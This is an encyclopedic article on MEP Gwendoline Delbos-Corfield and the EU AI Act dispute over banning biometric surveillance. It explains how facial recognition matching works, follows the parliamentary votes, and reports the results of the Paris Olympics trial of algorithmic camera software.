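# Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield and the campaign to ban biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act

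## Who Delbos-Corfield is and what the AI Act had to decide

Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield is a French Green politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. In that time the European Union wrote the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence. One of the longest disputes over the text was about facial recognition in public places, particularly whether police may use cameras and software to pick out people they are looking for in a street or station. Delbos-Corfield wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification, as lawyers call this practice. The term means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database.

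Plenty of others wanted the same thing, and several of them were closer to the negotiating table than she was.

### Her offices

Delbos-Corfield was born in Solihull, England, and entered politics in France. She was a councillor in Grenoble from 2008 to 2014 and in the Rhône-Alpes region from 2010 to 2015, and she spent seven years on the executive committee of the European Green Party. In Parliament she joined Greens/EFA, the group of Greens and regionalist parties, and became one of its deputy chairs. In January 2023 the group chose her to run for Vice-President of Parliament on an anti-corruption platform (Greens/EFA, 2023).

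Greens/EFA's campaign page, *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield for Vice-President of the European Parliament*, lists her committee seats. She was a full member of the committees on constitutional affairs and on women's rights, and of the inquiry into Pegasus, a spyware product that governments have used to break into phones. She was a substitute on the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which handles policing and data protection. A substitute can attend and speak, but votes only when standing in for an absent full member.

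Minutes from the European Parliament (2023) list her among the five members who spoke in October 2023 when LIBE questioned Anu Talus, head of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators. But she did not vote on the AI Act in committee. The May 2023 roll call, printed in the committee report from the European Parliament (2023), lists eleven Greens/EFA members, all voting in favour, and she is not among them.

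Delbos-Corfield spent most of her time on Hungary. A Green has led Parliament's work on the rule of law there for several terms, and she took over the file in 2019. "It was a big part of my job," she told Katalin Halmai in a 2025 interview. Her task was to advance the procedure under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which can end in a member state losing its vote in the Council, where national governments sit. In September 2022 Parliament backed her report, which described Hungary as a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". She said that day that citizens were losing their rights while "autocrats and oligarchs" stripped the state (Greens/EFA, *MEPs recognise Hungary no longer fully democratic*, 2022).

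Her position on police cameras may have been a lesson from Budapest, but she does not make that link in the 2022 statement or the 2025 interview, neither of which touches on surveillance or AI. The Pegasus inquiry dealt with hacked phones, which is a different problem from cameras in a square.

Biographies of her differ on how central digital questions were to her work. YIHR's conference profile, *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield*, lists digital rights among her four or so fields. The Green European Journal's author page, also titled *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield*, mentions only constitutional affairs and the rule of law. That page, where her latest article dates from April 2025, lists her as co-president of the Green European Foundation.

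### How the AI Act became law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws. Parliament and the Council then each decide what they want to change, and the law passes only if both agree on the same text.

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament gave it jointly to two committees, LIBE and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and let five others submit opinions. A draft law in committee often attracts thousands of amendments, which negotiators reduce to compromises before the committee votes. The two committees voted on 11 May 2023. On 14 June 2023, the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position, which had no legal force of its own. The Council had settled its position in December 2022.

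Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue. The trilogue opened on the evening of the June vote, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, and ended on 8 December 2023 after a last round of more than 37 hours, according to its *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Once a trilogue deal returns to the plenary, members have little chance to change it, so a member who dislikes one article has to decide whether to vote against the whole law. Parliament held that final vote on 13 March 2024.

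In Parliament, the rapporteur leads work on a text, drafts the report, looks for a majority and speaks for Parliament in the trilogue. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. Because two committees were in charge of the AI Act, it had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) names them as leading the discussions. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, as a shadow rapporteur. Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky negotiated for Greens/EFA, and Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate in the same group, wrote the culture committee's opinion.

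Delbos-Corfield had none of these jobs. Like any member, she could table amendments and vote in plenary, seek speaking time, and sign letters. She also had whatever influence a deputy chair has over her own group.

### How remote biometric identification works

The argument was mostly about one case, a live camera in a station. The police first prepare a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. A neural network turns each photograph into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes the face. Its developers have trained it to produce nearly the same list for two pictures of the same person and very different lists for pictures of different people.

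The camera then films the crowd. The software finds every face in the frame, makes a template of each one and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold set by the operator, the system sends an alert, usually with the two pictures side by side. An officer then decides whether to stop the person.

The threshold is where the trouble lies. Set it high and the system misses people who are on the list, because of bad light or a turned head. Set it low and it flags strangers. Some invented but plausible numbers show how this plays out. Say that the watchlist has 1,000 faces and that comparing two different people produces a false match once in a million times. The software compares each passer-by with all 1,000 entries, so the chance of a false alert is roughly

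1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000

for each person. If 100,000 people walk through in a day, about 100 of them will set off an alert for no reason. If ten people from the list are also in the crowd and the system catches nine, the police get around 109 alerts, of which nine are right. A system can be extremely accurate on each comparison and still be wrong most of the times it raises the alarm, simply because there are so many more strangers than suspects.

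To find one suspect's face, the software also has to make a template of everyone who passes, which is why campaigners talk of "biometric mass surveillance". They use this term, which is broader than the legal one, for any such system aimed at everybody in a public place. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the report of a workshop held in April 2021, points out that the Commission's term also covered recognition by voice or by gait, the way a person walks.

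Three other technologies often get mixed up with this one.

Unlocking a phone uses the same kind of template, but the phone compares the face in front of it only with the one its owner enrolled. The owner knows about it and wants it to work. Engineers call this verification, and nobody in the dispute was trying to ban it.

Retrospective identification, which lawyers call "post" identification, is the same search run later, on recordings. An investigator might look for a match to a still of a robber in a police database, which is a fairly limited search. An investigator could also search weeks of stored footage from a whole city for one person's face and reconstruct where that person went and whom they met. Both count as retrospective. The Commission defined identification as "real-time" if filming, comparing and identifying happened without a significant gap, so a system with only short pauses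 still counted as real-time.

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that scans camera images for predefined events or behaviour, such as a crowd surge, an abandoned bag or someone walking against the flow. It does not need to create a face template or identify anyone. On a plain reading, a ban on remote biometric identification therefore does not cover it, and that gap later became important in France.

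### What the Commission proposed in April 2021

The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. Most would face no new rules, some would have to tell people that they were dealing with AI, and a list of "high-risk" systems would have to meet technical and organisational requirements. Article 5 covered the highest tier, the practices that the Commission wanted to prohibit. *AI Act proposal*, which Kilian Gross (2021) presented to national governments on the Commission's behalf, lists four: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement.

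So the draft did contain a ban, in publicly accessible places. It also contained three exceptions, each of which applied only where use was "strictly necessary". As Ni Loideain (2021) sets them out, police could use live identification for:

1. a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
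3. finding, identifying or prosecuting someone who had committed, or was suspected of, an offence on the list that the EU uses for its arrest warrant.

The arrest-warrant exception is much the widest. Its list of 32 kinds of offence includes fraud and product piracy as well as terrorism and murder. The Commission narrowed it by requiring that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned, which is not a very high threshold in most countries. Ni Loideain, writing for a university law centre in London, called the objectives "broadly defined" and put her discussion under a heading that said there was no ban on police use of live facial recognition at all. Her heading slightly overstates the point, since police could not have left the cameras running just in case they spotted someone, but her view is understandable.

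A judge or an independent administrative authority also had to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police could start first and request approval during the operation or afterwards, as Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023) explain in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*. A country that wanted to use the exceptions had to provide for them in its own law. Any system the police used under an exception still counted as high-risk, so it had to meet requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

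The uses the Commission left out of the ban were at least as important as the exceptions to it. The Commission classed retrospective identification by police as high-risk instead of prohibiting it. Under Article 5, a force that could not lawfully scan a demonstration live could record it and run the faces through the software the following week, without a judge's approval or a list of permitted purposes. The prohibition also did not cover private companies, or public bodies doing something other than law enforcement. If a shopping centre checked visitors against a list of banned customers, the high-risk rules would have applied, along with the EU's general data protection law, which does restrict the use of biometric data. The ban covered only the use of live identification, so companies could go on developing and selling the systems.

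Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas found the treatment of companies odd, and asked why the Commission seemed to trust them more than the police. They otherwise thought the proposal struck a reasonable balance. Arguing from the police side, they said an absolute ban would stop officers from using the technology to find a missing child or prevent an attack. Some governments had gone further and asked in June 2021 for a separate law on police AI, but got little support. When the Council agreed its position in December 2022, it kept the Commission's structure and widened the arrest-warrant exception to include other offences punishable by at least five years. But it also tightened the rules by bringing private bodies that act for the police under the same conditions.

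The EU's own privacy regulators, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, took the opposite position in June 2021, jointly recommending a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. Two months later, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, demanded in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that lawmakers prohibit remote biometric identification in such spaces "for any purpose".

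In this dispute, a full ban meant removing all three exceptions and covering recordings as well as live cameras, and companies as well as police. Not everyone who called for "a ban" wanted all of this. A member of Parliament could oppose live facial recognition entirely and still accept searches of recordings with a judge's approval, which was roughly the position of the majority that formed in June 2023.

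## 2020 to June 2023: the case for a full ban and Parliament's votes for it

Delbos-Corfield was working on AI, though not on cameras, almost a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May and June 2020 she tabled 19 amendments to two draft opinions on AI in education, culture and the audiovisual sector. An opinion is one committee's advice to the committee writing the main report. She was shadow rapporteur for both opinions, and Parltrack's *Activities of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD related to 2020/2017(INI)* lists seven of her amendments in LIBE and twelve in the women's rights committee.

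Most of these amendments deal with who builds AI and whose data goes into it. She wanted the women's rights committee to warn that a small group of mostly white, wealthy and highly educated men was designing and financing the technology, and that this could increase inequality. Another amendment concerns gaps in the data on disadvantaged groups. In LIBE she wanted the principles of EU data protection law to bind AI developers and users instead of merely guiding them. She also wanted people to be able to have a human check automated decisions about them, especially those made by public authorities.

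None of the 19 mentions facial recognition. The closest she came to surveillance was an amendment saying that tools for finding illegal content should not lead to a general duty to monitor what is online. Her concern with biased data carried over to what she later said about police cameras, though it would be a stretch to call this the start of a campaign against them.

### Her own case for a ban

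She made that case in *Reinforce rights, not racism*, a conversation with Laurence Meyer of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases over digital rights. The conversation is undated, but they talk about the Commission's proposal as something new. Most of it is about discrimination. Delbos-Corfield said the software makes more mistakes with women, people with darker skin and other marginalised groups. She cited a study in which commercial programs were wrong about more than 34% of darker-skinned women and less than 0.8% of light-skinned men.

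Those programs were classifying people by gender, as she said. Matching a face to a watchlist is a different task. Her figure is decent evidence that developers had neglected some faces, but it doesn't measure how often a police system would flag the wrong woman.

Her other worry was about governments. She said the Hungarian state was already restricting the lives of LGBTIQ+ people, and that an autocratic government could use biometric technology to "monitor and control the lives of their political opponents". She also mentioned Belgrade, where the Serbian government seemed to have started installing facial recognition cameras.

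She finished by saying that "we have a real opportunity to ban biometric mass surveillance". She did not discuss the Commission's three exceptions or searches of recordings. Her group's campaign page, Greens/EFA's *Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, is a little more specific. The group wanted to prohibit cameras that identify people, monitor their mood or follow where they go, while still letting people unlock their phones with their faces. But it described its target as "indiscriminate" surveillance, which may or may not include searching one day's footage for one suspect.

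The group also paid for a study, which it published in February 2022. The study, Greens/EFA's *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies* (2022), argues for banning biometric recognition at least in publicly accessible places, on the ground that governments have shown no evidence that it works. It also calls the alternative "the road to totalitarianism", which is rather overstated. Estelle de Marco, a French jurist, led the research. Delbos-Corfield is the only member of Parliament listed as responsible for the study, which presumably means she sponsored it within the group. Greens/EFA's *Race to the bottom* (2022), which announced the launch webinar, lists de Marco and two others as speakers, but not Delbos-Corfield.

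### The resolution of October 2021

By then Parliament had already voted on the subject once. On 6 October 2021 it adopted a resolution on AI in policing and criminal justice, drafted by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat. Campaigners remember it as the vote for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), shows something patchier. Members called for:

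- a permanent ban on automatically recognising people in public by features other than the face, such as gait, voice or DNA;
- a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, with an exception for identifying victims of crime;
- a ban on the use of private face databases such as the one owned by Clearview AI, a company that collected photographs from the web;
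- a ban on any processing of biometric data by police that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible places.

Parliament was therefore stricter about gait recognition than about facial recognition. Campaigners usually quote the last item, but whether it covers a live watchlist search depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, cautiously wrote that the ban applied to facial recognition "at least in the form of mass surveillance in public spaces".

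Parliament adopted the resolution on its own initiative, so it was not binding and the Commission could ignore it. The vote still mattered because the same members would soon have to amend the AI Act. Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, told colleagues that the vote was a signal for that law.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, saw it the same way. Some of its members tabled amendments to remove the call for a ban, and Parliament rejected them on 5 October, as Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reported. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who led the Greens/EFA campaign, gave the count to the trade news site Biometric Update. Its article *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* reported that 403 members voted to keep the language and 259 to strike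 it, with 30 abstentions. The whole resolution then passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. If Breyer's count is right, more members voted to keep the call for a ban than voted for the resolution containing it.

Delbos-Corfield did not speak in the debate on 4 October or add a written statement to it. Kim van Sparrentak spoke for the group. The totals do not show how Delbos-Corfield voted.

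### Missing children, terrorists and judges

In that debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian speaking for the EPP, said police should be able to use facial recognition in public spaces, with limits on time and place, democratic oversight and prior authorisation where necessary. Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian in the same group, listed cases for its use: a missing child, a concrete and imminent terrorist threat, and the search for people suspected of serious crimes. These roughly match the Commission's three exceptions. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spaniard, said he preferred guarantees to absolute prohibitions and pointed to the judicial authorisation in his group's amendments.

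The missing child is the hardest case for anyone who wants a full ban. The police have one photograph to compare with the faces of passers-by. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, as in the invented example in the previous section, and 100,000 people pass by each day, it produces a false alert about once every ten days. The police might find the child, and they would rarely stop anyone by mistake. Anyone who opposes this use has to show that it causes some other harm.

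Opponents answered that the cameras and software would have to be in the station before the child disappeared, and that police forces and ministers would then think of other uses for them. This is a prediction about institutions, and someone who fully accepts the EPP's example can still believe it. Cornelia Ernst, of the Left group, said that she did not want face matching to creep into standard police work. EDRi's campaigners later called the exceptions a possible "blueprint" for mass surveillance.

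The Commission's examples were weaker than the EPP's. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, cited the murder of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, in which police caught the suspects within an hour, starting from part of a number plate. She also cited a German state where police had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse investigations, far more than officers could look through. Both are good reasons for the police to have software, but neither involves picking a face out of a crowd, and a ban on remote biometric identification would not have affected them. Fabienne Keller, a French liberal, gave a more relevant example when she said that facial recognition had helped investigators identify and arrest suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015. However, this supports searching recordings more than it supports using live cameras.

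Van Sparrentak replied to the EPP that an AI camera cannot detect radicalisation and that San Francisco and Boston had already banned biometric surveillance in public. She added that crime had fallen in New York and Boston when community policing replaced predictive policing. Predictive policing is a different technology, though, so this point does little to answer the missing-child argument.

Vitanov argued that people may stop going to strikes and demonstrations if software can recognise anyone, because they would lose the protection of not standing out in a crowd. Marcel Kolaja, the Czech Pirate in Greens/EFA, worried that journalists could not work safely under mass surveillance. Breyer later said that constant monitoring stops people from standing up "freely and courageously" for their rights. Greens/EFA's *Vote to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe* reproduces a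 letter about the Paris Olympics, signed by Delbos-Corfield, that contains an almost identical sentence.

Limits on time and place partly answer this objection. If a judge approves a search for one terrorist in one station on one afternoon, next week's march is unaffected. But a marcher looking up at a camera cannot tell what a judge has approved, and people stay at home because of what they believe the camera does. None of the speakers offered any evidence of how many would stay at home.

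Prior authorisation by a judge is a weak safeguard where judges are not independent. Brando Benifei, who would become co-rapporteur on the AI Act, asked members to think of states or cities less attentive to the separation of powers, and concluded that Parliament should delete the exceptions from Article 5. Delbos-Corfield's Hungarian example supports the same objection, although she didn't mention courts. The EPP speakers did not address it. They could have replied that a government that controls its judges may well ignore a ban too. A ban would still be easier to enforce, because a live system would be illegal even with a warrant, and the Commission would not have to argue about whether a particular threat was imminent.

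On discrimination, Delbos-Corfield talked about error rates, but Meyer made a point in their conversation that seems stronger. Even if the software never confuses two faces, it still searches for whoever the police have put on the list. Meyer's example was the Gangs Matrix, a London police database that included many young Black men who had never been accused of a crime. A perfectly accurate camera connected to that database would keep finding them. The EPP's condition, in Vandenkendelaere's words, was that there be "no room for bias", which is easier to test in software than in a list. Zarzalejos, defending the technology, remarked that the racist bias in the foreign cases colleagues had cited did not seem to lie in the algorithms. Meyer's example also shows bias coming from outside the algorithm, but as an argument against the technology.

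### False alerts, and what better software would change

Breyer often criticized the technology as inaccurate. In a press release that appears in EU Reporter's *Biometric mass surveillance*, he spoke of "error rates of up to 99 percent". Johansson told Parliament that accuracy had significantly increased in recent years, and both claims were probably true.

This illustration uses the same crowd as the previous section, with 100,000 passers-by, 10 of them on the watchlist, and a system that detects 90% of those 10. The false-match rate, which is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly matches to someone on it, now varies.

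| False-match rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | about 92% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 1 | about 10% |

At the higher rate, and with one wanted person in the crowd instead of ten, about 99% of the alerts would be wrong. Breyer may have meant something like this, but he did not say what his figure was a percentage of.

Making the software a hundred times better turns it from a nuisance into a tool that a police chief would be happy to use. Johansson added that experts must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. That is a reasonable safeguard with ten alerts a day, but 109 alerts mean comparing many pairs of photographs, and an officer in a hurry will occasionally stop the wrong person.

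So the argument from false alerts will not hold indefinitely, and a campaign that relies on it may have no case in a few years. But the rate per passer-by also depends on the length of the list. If the rate is 0.001% for a list of 1,000 faces, it rises to roughly 0.1% for a list of 100,000, which brings back the hundred wrong alerts. Wider exceptions mean longer lists, which can cancel the whole improvement.

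Unequal error rates may also shrink as developers train on more varied faces. But better software would not resolve the other objections. It would not change who is on the list or stop a minister from trying to add more offences to it. If anything, it would strengthen the protest argument, because demonstrators have most reason to fear a system that never errs. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, took this position in 2022, saying that Parliament could not accept such systems "even if we could have systems without any error rates".

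### From the amendments of 2022 to the vote of June 2023

In June 2022 members of the two lead committees tabled their amendments to the AI Act. In EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022), the Reclaim Your Face coalition counted 24 members, from five groups, who wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in public, whether live or from recordings. Another 18 wanted to ban live identification by anyone, without exceptions, but not identification from recordings. Three EPP members wanted no prohibition, only the high-risk rules. Another 14 members, including both of the EPP's shadow rapporteurs, accepted a ban in principle but wanted it to be looser.

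The coalition announced that its 24 champions "represent" 158 members, a campaign figure that counts a whole group when one champion signed for it. The 18 matter more, because Parliament's eventual position was close to theirs. EDRi does not name the 24, and it is unclear whether Delbos-Corfield tabled any amendment to the AI Act.

Dragoş Tudorache, the other co-rapporteur, had opposed a ban earlier that year. By September he was saying that "the prevailing position in this house is to support the ban", as Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported. His liberal group, Renew, had joined the Greens and the Social Democrats in supporting a ban, which made a majority likely.

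On 8 November 2022 ten MEPs from four groups hosted an event with civil society organisations to hold that majority together. Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022) lists Patrick Breyer, Sergey Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak as hosts from the group, but not Delbos-Corfield. Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* reports that several negotiators promised not to accept a final deal without a ban. Benifei said the ban had to cover public and private users, and identification both in real time and afterwards. Hahn was less optimistic, saying that Germany was the only government in the Council actually opposed to the technology and that she would not take it for granted that a ban would reach the final law.

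The committee compromise, which Parliament debated on 13 June 2023, fell short of what Benifei had wanted because it still let police search recordings. In the debate he defended this as a balance that would let police, when the worst happens, use retrospective identification to pursue crimes already committed, under the control of a judge. In a written statement, Vandenkendelaere praised the law as a whole but still wanted live identification in very exceptional cases, again citing a missing child and a terrorist on the run. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, also opposed a complete ban. He wrote that if nobody could use the technology, nobody in Europe would develop it. Delbos-Corfield again did not speak or submit a statement.

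Parliament adopted its position the next day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The count overstates support for the ban because members were voting on the entire law, and a member like Vandenkendelaere could back it while disliking one article. It also does not show how Delbos-Corfield voted.

Parliament voted for the full ban campaigners wanted on real-time remote biometric identification in public, with none of the Commission's exceptions. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) notes that negotiators from all seven political groups had agreed to the deal. Parliament also voted to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as race or religion, and the untargeted collection of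 face images from the internet or camera footage.

Supporters of a full ban had lost, or at least compromised, on recorded footage. Parliament accepted a judge's approval as a safeguard for stored footage, though it had refused the same safeguard for live cameras. The difference is defensible, because a search after a crime starts from a known event and the judge has time to read the file. But someone deciding whether to join a march still has to consider that they could be identified afterwards.

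## March 2023 onwards: the dispute over AI cameras at the Paris Olympics

In March 2023, two months before the committees in Brussels voted on the AI Act, the French National Assembly debated a bill for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Article 7 would let police and transport operators test algorithmic video surveillance, software that scans camera images for predefined events. Delbos-Corfield signed a letter asking deputies to delete the article. The French dispute led to a trial with published results, unlike the one over facial recognition in Brussels.

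### What Article 7 allowed

The provision became Article 10 of the final law, as the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique (2023), a coalition of French civil liberties groups, noted. *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023) allowed the software until 31 March 2025, and only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could analyse images from fixed cameras and drones, in and around venues and on the public transport serving them. Its sole function was "to detect, in real time, predetermined events" and alert the police, the fire services or the security staff of the national railway and Paris metro operators, SNCF and RATP.

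The law left the list of events to the government, which issued it by decree in August 2023:

- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going against the normal flow;
- a person or vehicle in a closed or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- a crowd that is too dense;
- the start of a fire.

So in March the two sides were arguing about a list that the government had not yet fixed.

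The government also had to consult the CNIL, the French data protection authority, before authorising the software. A prefect, who represents the state locally, then approved each use for up to a month and could renew the approval. Each decision had to be published with reasons. In Paris, these decisions were made by the prefect of police, whose own force was one of the users. By contrast, the Commission's draft AI Act required a judge or an independent authority to approve the use of live facial recognition.

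The law barred the software from using any biometric identification system, processing biometric data or applying facial recognition. It also banned automatic links between the software and other personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person.

### The letter of 17 March 2023

Forty-one members of the European Parliament signed the letter, which Greens/EFA published in English. Seventeen came from that group, nine from the Left and eight from the Social Democrats. The others were two liberals, two members of the conservative ECR group and three Catalans without a group. No EPP member signed. The signatories included Brando Benifei, the AI Act's co-rapporteur, and both Greens/EFA negotiators.

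Patrick Breyer presumably organised the letter, since his name comes first and the group's site lists him alone as the responsible member. Delbos-Corfield's name comes second in the English version and fourth in the French, *Votez pour mettre fin à la surveillance biométrique de masse en Europe !* (2023). She does not appear to have said anything about the Olympic cameras under her own name in the French press or on her group's site. She signed the letter because she wanted Article 7 removed, but it is unclear which of the arguments mattered most to her.

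The signatories warned that France would become the first member state "to explicitly attempt to legalise" the practice, setting a precedent that repressive governments would take as permission to do the same. Thirty-eight civil society organisations raised the same concern in ARTICLE 19's *Civil society public letter on the proposed French law* (2023). The word "explicitly" matters because Nice, Marseille and other French cities had already bought such systems before 2023. An Interior Ministry survey in *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection* (2025) also records an 18-month test of video analysis by the German federal police. The CNIL had said in 2022 that only a specific law could authorise such cameras for policing. A supporter of Article 7 could therefore argue that it regulated something cities were already doing, and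 an opponent could answer that the state should have stopped them.

The members also expected a chilling effect if the software could report anybody to the police for allegedly "anomalous" behaviour. In the French version, they predicted a uniform society in which nobody dares to stand out. The law did not use the word "anomalous", and its fixed list did restrict the software, but people fall over or walk the wrong way for ordinary reasons.

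Their argument about violence was weaker. They wrote that ordinary CCTV "has been shown not to prevent violence" and that automated analysis would not help either. The second claim does not follow from the first. Cameras may achieve little because hardly anyone watches them. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to monitor them. Software that tells operators which screen to look at is meant to solve this problem. The signatories had a stronger case when they complained that earlier trials had often ended with little published about the results.

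Finally, they objected that France would undermine the European Parliament's role by passing the bill while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and that Article 7 "risks clashing" with the future regulation.

### Did the bill clash with the AI Act?

Even a full ban on remote biometric identification would not have applied to Article 7, since the software did not identify anyone. The signatories relied instead on Parliament's non-binding resolution of 2021, which called for a ban on automated analysis of human features and "other biometric and behavioural signals". This is a better basis, because lying on the ground or walking against the flow might count as a behavioural signal, though an abandoned bag could not. But the position Parliament adopted in June 2023 had no general ban on analysing behaviour, and its narrower bans, such as the one on emotion recognition, did not cover the events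 on the French list.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argued that the software did process biometric data, because it could detect the way a person walks. The official evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) disagreed in its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). EU data protection law treats data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and the committee found that the software used no such data. It accepted that an operator could follow someone by eye from camera to camera after an alert, and noted that the legality of this was disputed.

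The evaluators also thought the trial was compatible with the final AI Act. They doubted that the software was high-risk, because they said it only improved the result of something a human had already done. That is hard to reconcile with how it worked, since the alert usually came before anyone had looked at the footage. But the Act allows high-risk systems, so the trial could be compatible with it either way. The letter's warning of a clash with the Act rested on the hope that Parliament would obtain a wider ban. The objection to France moving first did not depend on that.

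### The government's case and the vote

According to the Comité d'évaluation, the state's reasons were mostly about scale. The Games would be like holding 42 world championships at once, at about fifty sites, with more than 13 million spectators, and would need 22,000 private guards a day. The government wanted technology that would help the police do their work "without replacing them". It also wanted a model of "high-performing and ethical French AI" that would motivate the country's security industry. After the disorder at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022, the government's delegate for major sporting events and two Senate committees had recommended a legal basis for such software.

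The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, found no constitutional objection to a trial limited in time and place. The CNIL was more wary and called even an experimental deployment a turning point.

On 22 March, five days after the letter, the Green deputy Sandra Regol opened the argument for deleting Article 7. The debate record from the Assemblée nationale (2023) lists twelve amendments to remove the article, all of which failed, and the Assembly finished with it the next day. The Greens had won a smaller change in committee, where *Amendement N° CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023) required the government to publish the evaluation online. This addressed the complaint about trials that end quietly. Regol later sat on the evaluation committee.

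Parliament adopted the law on 12 April. At least sixty deputies challenged it, and on 17 May the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, upheld the camera provision with one reservation. Under the law, a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the conditions for it are no longer met, which the court interpreted to mean that the prefect must do so immediately.

### What the cameras did in 2024

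Operators first used the software live in April 2024, at a Black Eyed Peas concert. By the end of the year they had tried it at 33 events and about 70 places, with at most about 800 cameras. The state committed about €886,000 to the software contracts. Nearly all the results concern Wintics's software. Only the city of Cannes used a competitor's, from Videtics.

The results varied enormously by type of event. The percentages here come from the operators' raw counts, as the Comité d'évaluation published them.

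| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Closed area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 (67%) |
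| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Start of a fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |

The software was fairly good at spotting people in places where they should not be. It was bad at detecting abandoned objects, flagging benches, cleaning machines, puddles and people sitting still, particularly homeless people. It mistook headlights and illuminated signs for fires. The evaluators called its detection of falls very unsatisfactory, and in Cannes it once reported the pavement as a person on the ground. Only Cannes tested weapon detection, and people at the film festival there set off false alarms by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose.

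Correct alerts were often useless too. During the Olympics, RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts, and staff passed 14 of them to the command post. In the same period, 81 of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects were for cleaning equipment. At the festival in Cannes, the software raised 37,194 alarms, and none of those that staff checked required anyone to intervene.

Few interventions followed. The Paris police made one, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue. SNCF made four during the two Games, and RATP made a handful. Cannes sent officers to check one weapon, a blunt katana won at a funfair. The committee nevertheless called the software's operational value "limited but real" and considered it most useful at night and over large areas with few guards. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the cameras watched an uninhabited island where the police kept no permanent patrol.

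The Games were a poor test of the AI camera software. So many police officers and volunteers were on the ground that they would have noticed most incidents without it, and SNCF did not use it at the stations next to the Stade de France.

### How the letter's warnings held up

The evaluation mostly supports the signatories' doubts about the software's effectiveness. After nine months, the operators could identify very few incidents they would have missed without it. But the figures don't show that the software cannot work, because the evaluators had trouble counting the events it missed and had no comparable sites without it. They also could not test whether it prevents violence, since fights were not on the list.

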